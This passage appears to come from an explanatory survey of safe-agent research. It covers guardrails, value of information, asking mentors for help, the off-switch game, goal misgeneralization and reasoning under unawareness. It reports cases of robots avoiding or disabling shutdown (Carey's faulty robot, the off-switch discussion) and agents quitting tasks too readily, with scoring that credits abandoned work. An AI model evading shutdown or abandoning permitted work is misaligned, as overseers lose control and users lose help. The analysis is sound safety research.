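The average probability of harm is 0.0117. With κ at 0.2, the guardrail uses only theory A, and its estimate is 0.001. With κ at 0.05, it also uses B, and the estimate is 0.02. With κ at 0.005, it uses all three theories, and the estimate rises to 0.9. If the guardrail rejects actions with an estimate above 0.05, it saves the folder only when κ is 0.005.

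Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, as long as

κ < δ · P(truth)

where P(truth) is the probability the agent initially gave to the true theory. For example, if this was 0.01 and the designer wants the bound to hold with 95 percent probability, κ must be below 0.0005. The designer can choose δ, but can't know P(truth) without knowing which theory is true. The theorem therefore turns the choice of κ into an assumption about how much probability the agent gave the truth to begin with.

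They also prove a simpler result for data that always come from the same source. After enough observations, it is sufficient to use the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated harm, which is C in this example. The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. High rewards are good, but a reward above a hidden limit sets off an explosion that ends the game. With κ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With κ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

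The guardrail was also less reliable for dangerous actions. With a large κ, it often overestimated the probability of harm for fairly safe actions, but usually underestimated it for actions with a 50 percent probability of harm. An overall count of overestimates would not have shown this difference.

Even with perfect estimates, someone must choose a threshold. In the same game, a guardrail that used the true theory but allowed actions with up to a 10 percent risk still led to many explosions. If every turn carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. To keep its total risk below 5 percent over a thousand actions, an agent must keep the risk of each action to about 0.005 percent.

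Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful, and a low κ can keep these theories in the set indefinitely. A mentor might remedy this by demonstrating that such actions are safe.

### No setting suits every world

These agents behave predictably at the extremes. A quantilizer with q close to 0 takes the top-ranked action, and one with q at 1 imitates the base distribution. A pessimistic agent with β close to 1 avoids almost everything new. Choosing how conservative an agent should be between these extremes is hard because its performance depends on harms the designer hasn't specified.

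In the server example, the space freed minus the hidden harm is 100 − 50q − c/q, where c is the expected hidden harm of the administrator's plans. The best q is √(c/50), which is 0.01 if c is 0.005, 0.1 if c is 0.5, and 0.32 if c is 5. The designer can't calculate it because c measures harm that nobody thought to include.

Setting c too low does more harm here than setting it too high. If the designer chooses 0.01 when 0.32 is right, the result falls from about 68 to −400. If the designer chooses 0.32 when 0.01 is right, it falls only from 99 to 84. In this example, a designer who is unsure of c should lean toward caution.

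But inaction can also be dangerous. Suppose the disk agent finds an unfamiliar script that might either wipe the server or stop a wipe already under way. A very pessimistic agent will leave the script alone unless its mentor steps in. That saves the files if the script would have wiped them, but loses them if it would have stopped the wipe, and raising β doesn't help the agent tell which kind of script it has found.

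## When should an agent ask for help, gather information or do nothing?

The disk agent could find out what the unfamiliar script does by reading the code, running it on a copy of the server or asking the administrator. All of these take time, so the agent has to judge whether finding out is worth the delay.

### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of choosing with it minus the expected utility of choosing without it. If the disk agent knew whether the old folder was in use, it would delete an unused folder and archive a used one, for an expected utility of 9.92. Deleting the folder at once has an expected utility of 7.90, so a perfect answer is worth 2.02. If asking reduces utility by 1, perhaps because the owner has to stop work to check, it still gives 8.92, which is better than acting at once.

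This is the same quantity as the agent's least expected loss, and it changes with p, the probability that the folder is in use:

value of a perfect answer = the smaller of 202p and 3(1 − p)

At a cost of 1, the agent should therefore ask when p is between about 0.005 and 0.67. Otherwise it should act without asking, deleting the folder if p is below that range and archiving it if p is above.

Asking whenever entropy is high can't reproduce this range, because entropy is the same at 0.01, where the agent should ask, and at 0.99, where it shouldn't.

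Answers can also be wrong. Suppose a colleague of the owner replies instead and is right 90 percent of the time. If she says the folder is in use, p rises to 0.083 and the agent archives it. If she says it is unused, p falls to about 0.001 and the agent deletes it. Her answer is worth 1.52. If she were right less than about 59 percent of the time, neither reply would change the agent's choice, so her answer would be worth nothing.

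The agent calculates all this with its own probabilities. In the office where p is 0.2, an agent that still estimates it at 0.01 would not pay even 5 for the answer. An overconfident agent therefore asks too rarely in the cases where asking would help most.

### Irreversible actions

Information may also arrive later without anyone asking for it. Suppose the owner of the folder is on leave and will say in a month whether she needs it. Deleting an unused folder at that point is worth 9.5 instead of 10, because the space is freed a month later.

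| Plan | Folder unused | Folder in use | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −200 | 7.90 |
| Archive now and keep the archive | 7 | 2 | 6.95 |
| Archive now and delete in a month regardless | 9.5 | −200 | 7.41 |
| Archive now and delete in a month if the owner agrees | 9.5 | 2 | 9.43 |

An agent that overlooks the owner's return compares only the first three plans and deletes the folder now, while one that considers the return archives the folder and waits. The owner's reply adds 2.02 to the value of archiving but nothing to the value of deleting, because the agent can't act on the reply after deleting the folder.

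The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural land. They concluded that the expected benefit of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it removes. This adjustment makes a decision maker look averse to risk even if she only maximises expected value. Likewise, the disk agent can prefer archiving without an impact penalty, but it must anticipate what it will learn.

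Waiting isn't always right. If deleting the folder in a month were worth less than 7.96, the agent should delete it now. If nobody will ever report whether the folder is in use, keeping it has no extra value of this kind. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, for example if the disk fills up during the month and the server loses incoming mail.

### Heaven or Hell

Many learning agents have nobody to ask, so they find out what an action does by trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a state where it earns 0. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing in its experience indicates which action leads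 where.

Whatever strategy the agent uses, there is a world in which it chooses Hell with a probability of at least one half. Regret is the agent's shortfall from a reference policy, which in this example goes to Heaven. Over T steps, the agent's expected regret in that world is at least (T − 1)/2, so its average regret per step does not approach zero as T grows. A better learning method would not help, because the agent can find out which choice leads to Hell only by risking that choice.

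Most theories of learning avoid the problem of irreversible errors by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Some assume that the agent is returned to its starting state after each attempt, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Another approach judges the agent only by how well it acts in the states it reaches, so an agent trapped in a terrible state counts as a success if all its actions there are equally good.

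### Learning with a mentor

A mentor who shows an agent what to do can help it escape the dilemma, but access to a mentor isn't enough in general. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning an error that nobody can repair. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic.

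The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and uses a weighted vote to propose an action.
2. It looks for a similar earlier state, within a distance ε of the present one, where it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.
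4. At randomly chosen steps, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights, and lowers the weight of each policy that disagreed.

If the vote is to delete a folder of temporary files, and the administrator has already deleted a very similar folder when asked, the disk agent goes ahead. It asks first if the vote is to delete the payroll, because it finds no similar folder that the administrator chose to delete.

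The proof relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, this adds at most L times the distance between the two states to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. Each mistake the agent makes without asking therefore adds at most Lε. The weighted vote keeps such mistakes rare enough that, with a suitable ε, the total added risk shrinks as T grows. A catastrophe can't cost more than the reward from all T steps, so multiplying the added risk by T limits the reward the agent loses this way. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than

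T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The number of requests has a similar limit. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem about pessimistic agents, this one shows how fast.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, n, rises. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the limit on requests after a million steps is about 3 percent of steps when n is 1 and 53 percent when n is 10. When n is 10, the limit falls to 1 percent only after 10⁴⁴ steps.

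The theorem also requires the agent to measure the distance between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The distances must also reflect differences in danger. Two folders named "old backup" may look almost identical although only one contains the payroll, so the administrator's permission to delete one doesn't show that it is safe to delete the other. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the states would place such cases far apart. In their example, if the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray reached 3 millimetres, a good description would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as dissimilar. But the description must then already contain much of what the agent needs to know about safety.

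The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy is among the candidates, that the class of candidates isn't too complex, and that the mentor is available at every step. Because regret is the shortfall from the mentor's reward, an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still do a lot of damage.

### Learning with a safe fallback

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can safely abstain. At each step the agent receives an input and either commits, by following a policy it learned in training, or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it commits.

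Liaw and Plaut assume that committing earns a positive reward on one completely familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. They also assume that inputs arrive independently from one fixed source. For a run of T steps, the algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the ball. Inside the ball, it commits in each cell until the results show that committing there loses on average, and abstains there from then on.

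The agent gives every cell inside the ball the benefit of the doubt, so its caution comes from the size of the ball. If L is 1 and T is a million, the radius is 13.8. One commitment can then lose at most about 14 units, which the agent has plenty of time to make up. Without constants, the limit on regret is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first term is the agent's loss from finding out which cells are bad. The second is the reward it gives up by abstaining on distant inputs that might have been safe. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed source of inputs.

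Liaw and Plaut also prove that a cautious agent can't always succeed. Suppose every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose LT − 1 each time, and the agent can't find out which without committing. This is Heaven or Hell again, and no algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T in both worlds. But an agent that commits on its first step regardless of the input can do far worse. Its expected regret can be infinite if the source produces very distant inputs often enough.

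The ball grows with T, so an agent built for a longer run will experiment with stranger inputs. That makes sense if later gains can compensate for a loss, but deleting many temporary files may not make up for losing a firm's only payroll records. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T. Their algorithm also needs to know L and the amount of noise in the rewards, and it needs a safe fallback.

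### The off-switch game

In these models the designer decides that the agent may ask for help or decline to act. An agent that could avoid supervision would need a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive one from the value of information. A robot is considering an action whose utility U for a person is uncertain. The robot wants to maximise that person's utility and has three options:

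- Act at once, which is worth E[U].
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting immediately or of the robot switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The person's decision gives the robot free information about the sign of U, which can't make an agent that maximises expected utility worse off.

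Suppose the disk agent can only delete the folder or leave it alone, and the owner knows whether she needs it. Deleting at once is worth 7.90. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.90, so the agent gains 2.00 by giving her the chance to stop it.

The result changes if the owner can make mistakes. If she gives the wrong instruction with probability e, waiting has an expected value of 9.90 − 11.90e, so the agent prefers to wait only if e is below about 0.17. An agent that is certain the folder is unused expects 10 from deleting it and 10(1 − e) from waiting, so it will delete the folder without waiting for any owner who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot leaves its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

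Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of utility U, and π′ is its slope, which is steep if her decisions follow the utility closely. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot therefore gains most from deferring when it is uncertain and its supervisor is competent. By contrast, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, because the toddler is not a competent supervisor.

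Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument assumes a correctly built robot, whereas people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

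The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it thinks the risky action is better for either value, so an order to stop can't change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases reduce the expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person expects a loss whatever instructions she gives.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. Suppose the disk agent puts the probability that the owner needs the folder at one in 100,000. It then expects to gain only 0.002 by waiting for her approval, so a delay penalty of 0.01 is enough to make it go ahead, even if the true probability is one in five. If the agent's prior rules out an objection, it expects to gain nothing by waiting for her approval.

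One remedy is to make the robot obey the stop command regardless of its beliefs. In Carey's example, this raises the expected value to 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where people can stop it if it can take another route. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut itself down. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by stopping works only until it finds some small advantage in avoiding the switch. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends only on one small, verified component working, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

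*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent that is learning a person's goals will shut down when asked. Two are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The second is hard to meet when the person is stopping the agent because she has noticed something it missed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn her preferences in another way might disable its off switch, learn them and then decide for itself.

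### CoinRun

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure also has to recognise when it is unsure. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and gaps. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collects it about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and runs to the right-hand wall. The agent learned to run to the right instead of to reach the coin, and its training was equally consistent with both goals.

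Plaut reports results from a study by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to do this against a baseline that asked for help with a fixed probability at the start of each level. Elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than this random baseline.

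Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold, and in the other it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Asking at random works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing. With a 1 percent chance of asking at each step, it has a 39 percent chance of asking during a level that lasts 50 steps and a 99 percent chance during one that lasts 500. It therefore gets help mostly on levels that are going badly, without detecting anything unusual. This method would be little use if touching the wall were fatal, because the agent would often ask too late.

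An earlier study may explain why the detectors failed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a level with a moved coin looks familiar to the agent, and no threshold on those methods would make it ask in time. The mentor theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent measures distances between states correctly.

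These results come from one game and one way of training agents, and even the best methods had only moderate success. But training can also weaken uncertainty signals in language models. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between answering, using a tool, asking the user and admitting that it couldn't help. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty from 34.5 to 70.2 percent.

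When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded the model for being more certain of correct decisions than of wrong ones, its accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent after ordinary training. It answered directly when it shouldn't have in 5 percent of cases instead of 25, but its rate of unsupported tool calls was 18 percent instead of 6.

### Quitting risky tasks

An agent can also stop a task without explicitly measuring its uncertainty. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions alone would make language models do this. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, a user wants to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains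 two addresses.

Each of 12 models did every task under three sets of instructions. The standard instructions did not mention quitting. The second set added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told it to quit if every available action might cause harm, or if it lacked the information to act safely, but to continue if it could take a safe action or safely find out more. A language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

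Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and barely changed helpfulness. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address, while the agent with detailed instructions stopped and asked. The table compares the standard and detailed instructions for five of the models.

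| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, partly because some models seldom quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The models also averaged only 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness under the standard instructions, so their scores had little room to fall. ToolEmu's tasks are hazardous by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

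The scoring also favours quitting. An agent that makes no risky tool calls gets the full 3 points for safety, even if it quits every task immediately. Quitting should lower its helpfulness score, but the scorer seems to have given credit for some abandoned tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet finished only 28 percent of its tasks. Even with full marks on those and zero on the rest, it would have averaged 0.83 for helpfulness, but it scored 1.03. Stopping to ask which Bitcoin address to use may well deserve some credit, but with such credit included, a loss of 0.03 in helpfulness doesn't mean that the agents completed almost as much work.

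Qwen3-32B did the scoring, simulated the tools and was also one of the models tested. Plaut adds that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling an agent to be careful, which would require a comparison with safety instructions that don't mention quitting. Bonagiri and colleagues regard quitting as a crude response and suggest that future agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

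## What if the real consequence is not among those the agent considers?

A consequence that appears in none of an agent's hypotheses gives the agent no reason to ask for help, wait or quit. Several guarantees for cautious agents avoid this problem by assuming that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. The guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and for the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues both depend on this assumption.

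### Realizability

These guarantees assume realizability, which means that the agent's prior gives nonzero probability to the process that actually generates its observations. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent can't generally meet this condition if it is part of the world it acts in.

The main obstacle is the agent's limited memory. An exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, which alone would fill that memory. An agent with N bits of memory can be in 2ᴺ different states, but a world that consists of this agent and one light switch has 2ᴺ⁺¹ states, so the agent can't have a separate internal state for each state of the world. A Bayesian agent would need far more memory, because it has to represent many possible worlds at once.

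Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent could still hold a short description of its universe that happens to be correct, such as the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. But it could work out only a few of their consequences, and it can't test a hypothesis against observations without knowing what the hypothesis predicts. The disk agent could know the physics of the server room and still not know whether anybody needs the folder.

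More memory doesn't help if a forecast changes the thing it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something else, so no map can be right. Games raise a similar difficulty because each player tries to predict the others. A device called a reflective oracle lets every player assign some probability to what the others will actually do, but it requires players with unlimited computing power.

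One guarantee survives without realizability. Suppose the agent's prior gives hypothesis h a weight of π(h). The probability the agent assigns to any sequence of observations is then at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns to it. Under log loss, the agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most

log(1/π(h))

If an agent starts with a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, its predictions will never be more than about 10 bits worse in total than those of the best hypothesis, however long it runs. But the best hypothesis may be poor, and the bound covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may still swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be uncalibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly off. For actions, they report that the known optimality results for AIXI, an idealised agent that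 considers every computable environment, all assume realizability.

### Confidence in a wrong model

Suppose the disk agent moves to an office where 10 percent of old folders are in use. It considers only two hypotheses, a quiet office with a rate of 1 percent and a busy office with a rate of 50 percent, and it gives them equal probability. It then examines 100 folders and finds 10 in use. Each folder in use is 50 times as probable in the busy office, and each unused folder is 1.98 times as probable in the quiet one. The odds in favour of the quiet office are now

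1.98⁹⁰ / 50¹⁰ ≈ 5,000,000,000 to 1

The agent is practically certain that 1 percent of folders are in use, so it calculates an expected utility of 7.90 for deleting a folder. The true rate is 10 percent, so the true expected utility of deleting is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, compared with 6.5 for archiving. More folders from the same office would make the agent even more certain of the wrong rate.

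Mutual information would not reveal the problem, because only one of the agent's hypotheses still has any weight. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal it either, since it compares hypotheses only with one another, and it favors the quiet hypothesis because the busy one fits the data even worse. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding ten or more folders in use among a hundred would be less than one in ten million.

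The agent would have recovered if it had given the true rate almost any prior probability above zero, because Bayesian learning can correct a prior that is far too low but leaves a prior of zero unchanged. With a prior probability of one in a million for a rate of 10 percent, the same hundred folders would have made that rate the most probable, with odds of almost 4 to 1 in its favour.

### Coarse and missing outcomes

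The agent in this example knew what could happen to a folder and was wrong about how often. Its knowledge can also fall short in ways that no probability would fix:

| What the agent lacks | Example | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a known outcome | It doesn't know how many old folders are in use | It can work with a range of probabilities, such as a credal set |
| A detailed description of a known kind of outcome | "In use" covers both an old lunch menu and a hospital's table of drug doses | No single utility fits "in use" |
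| Any idea of the outcome | A door-control program looks for the folder every night and locks the building's exits if it is gone | The outcome has neither a probability nor a utility |

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, uses "unawareness" for both coarse descriptions and outcomes nobody has thought of. Both differ from ordinary uncertainty about a loss, where an agent that thinks the loss is equally likely to be 200 or 400 can average the two. An agent that has never distinguished the lunch menu from the drug doses can't do this, because it has no separate losses to average.

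The remedies also differ. An agent can learn an unknown rate from more data, provided the data come from the right place. The hidden setting on the archive server was hard to learn about, but the agent's model at least had a variable for it. An agent with a coarse description can ask what the folder is for, but it won't know there is anything to ask if it has never imagined a door-control program.

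### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked in 2013 how an agent should revise its probabilities when it discovers a new possibility. Under Bayes' rule, an agent that rules out some outcomes keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the others. Karni and Vierø derived a rule that works the other way round, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a new outcome appears, the agent takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. If the new outcome gets probability δ, each old outcome s gets

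p′(s) = (1 − δ) · p(s)

Suppose the disk agent, back in its original office, learns about the door-control program and gives it a δ of 0.001. The probability that the folder is unused falls from 0.99 to 0.98901, and the probability that somebody needs it falls from 0.01 to 0.00999, so the ratio between them is still 99 to 1.

Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't determine δ, although the agent's choice can depend almost entirely on it. Suppose locking the exits has a utility of −10,000, and archiving leaves a marker that satisfies the program, so that archiving is still worth 2 in that case. The agent should then archive the folder if δ is above about one in 10,500, but the rule allows values of δ on either side of that figure.

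Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. If the agent learns that programs as well as people rely on old folders, it has reason to think that folders are in use more often than it supposed. It seems right for the agent to add the new outcome by Karni and Vierø's rule first, and then treat the discovery as evidence in the usual way. But a single line in a log may both reveal the new outcome and be evidence about the old ones, and somebody has to decide how much of the change in probabilities to attribute to each step.

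Reverse Bayesianism applies only once the agent has thought of the outcome. It keeps the agent's beliefs consistent after a discovery, but it doesn't estimate what remains undiscovered or protect anyone from it.

### Surprise as evidence against the model

An agent may learn from the results of its own actions that its model is incomplete. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that is unsure which causal model of the world is right. Ordinary Bayesian updating fails if the agent observes something that all its models rule out, because the calculation divides by zero. Halpern and his colleagues therefore add fallback beliefs for every observation, including those the agent considered impossible.

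The example is a well-known story from British India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. In the model, the number of snakes can be 0, 1 or 2. Each unit of snakes lowers the governor's utility by 2, and paying the bounty lowers it by 1. The governor's own causal model has no variable for breeding.

| Policy | Snakes expected | Utility expected | Snakes observed | Utility observed |
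|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The governor introduces the bounty, sees the number of snakes rise, and drops his model because it can't explain the increase. He adopts one that includes snake breeding and withdraws the bounty. The surprise was useful evidence, but he had to cause the damage to get it. Likewise, a disk agent that learns about the door-control program this way does so only after the exits have locked.

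The agent also needs a way to find a new model. Halpern and colleagues simply give the governor fallback beliefs that contain the truth. They treat these beliefs as an outsider's description of how he will react, not as beliefs he holds in advance. Their theory is therefore better at explaining when an agent should give up its model than how it should find the next one.

Some wrong models never produce a surprise. In a second example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises each day, as the tribe's model predicts, so the tribe never tries a morning without the ritual. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that looks best yields no evidence against the beliefs it is based on. Caution can create such states. A disk agent that wrongly believes a restart would destroy its server will never restart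 it, so it will never learn that its belief is wrong.

Surprises are even rarer when outcomes depend on chance. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent with two options, which we can picture as levers. In one of its models, the right lever pays out three times in four and the left lever half the time. The other model reverses the levers. In fact, both pay out half the time. If the agent kept pulling the right lever, the results would match the second model, so it would switch to the left. The results would then match the first model, so it would switch back. It keeps switching forever because no single result can rule out either model.

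The office agent with two hypotheses has the same problem. If 1 percent of folders are in use, finding ten in use out of a hundred is extremely improbable but not impossible. A designer could tell the agent to distrust all its models whenever even the best one gives the data a probability below some cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million, this agent would have raised an alarm after a hundred folders. But the designer must also choose the cutoff, and the alarm doesn't identify what is missing.

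Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that expects to be surprised. It gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something it can't explain, and gives such discoveries a single value v*. Each action then scores

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (value under the agent's current models)

Suppose the disk agent sets v* at −500 and expects a surprise from one in a hundred deletions and one in a thousand archivings. Deleting scores −5 + 0.99 × 7.90 = 2.82 and archiving scores −0.5 + 0.999 × 6.95 = 6.44, so it archives. If v* were positive, an agent with poor known options would seek surprises instead, which may be more suitable for doing science than for managing other people's files.

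Of the proposals in this area, this comes closest to measuring unconceived consequences, but ξ and v* are both guesses. Past experience can inform ξ through the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use for unseen species. It sets the probability that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If six kinds of consequence appeared exactly once in 1,000 deletions, about 0.6 percent of further deletions should have a new kind of consequence, as long as they resemble the earlier ones. No comparable estimate exists for v*, since a record of mild surprises doesn't limit how bad the next one can be. Using one v* for all actions is also a strong simplification, because a surprise from reading a file is usually less serious than a surprise from deleting it.

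### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a different approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis in an ordinary prior must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

An agent might observe a stream of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated for it to represent. None of the agent's complete models is true. But the hypothesis "every second bit is 0", understood as the set of all distributions with this property, is true and easy to store. The agent can use it without knowing anything about the other bits.

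The agent then applies the worst-case rule to the set. Kosoy and Appel replace realizability with the weaker condition that the real world belongs to at least one of the sets the agent considers. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, its results approach or exceed the highest worst-case value that any true hypothesis guarantees. Their update rule also accounts for what the agent's policy would have earned if events had gone differently, so the agent doesn't abandon its plan as the agent betting on Ellsberg's urn did.

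Suppose the disk agent holds the hypothesis that archiving a folder always yields a utility of at least 2, and that the lowest possible utility is −10,000. The hypothesis doesn't limit how bad deletion could be, so deletion scores −10,000 and the agent archives the folder. It therefore avoids locking the exits, even though it never considered that consequence.

This limits the damage from a consequence the agent hasn't considered, but doesn't measure that consequence. The −10,000 is the lowest score on the scale, and deletion would receive it even if it were harmless. The guarantee also depends on the partial hypothesis being true, so it would not apply if archiving also set off the door-control program. If the agent gave up the hypothesis about archiving, every action, including doing nothing, might score −10,000, and the worst-case rule would give the agent no reason to prefer one action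 to another.

Nor does replacing single distributions with sets help an agent in the Heaven or Hell problem, which still has no safe way to learn.

### Inverse reward design

Sometimes the agent can perceive something the designer failed to imagine. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) addresses this case. In its main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot, but the robot later encounters some.

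A robot that takes the reward function literally will treat lava however the formula happens to treat it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and as evidence only about the places she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in testing:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the true reward the robot earns in the test environment when it follows the stated reward, and β is how reliable the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the stated one. Since the test environment has no lava, V is the same however good or bad lava is. The stated reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

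A robot that is unsure about lava may still walk through it. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take 10 steps across two squares of lava or 14 steps around them. It assigns equal probability to values of −20, 0 and +20 for each square of lava. On average, crossing is worth −10 and the detour is worth −14, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. In the worst case, crossing is worth −50, so a robot that uses the worst-case rule takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with this kind of cautious planning, and their robots entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The same caution would also make a robot avoid gold if its designer had never mentioned gold.

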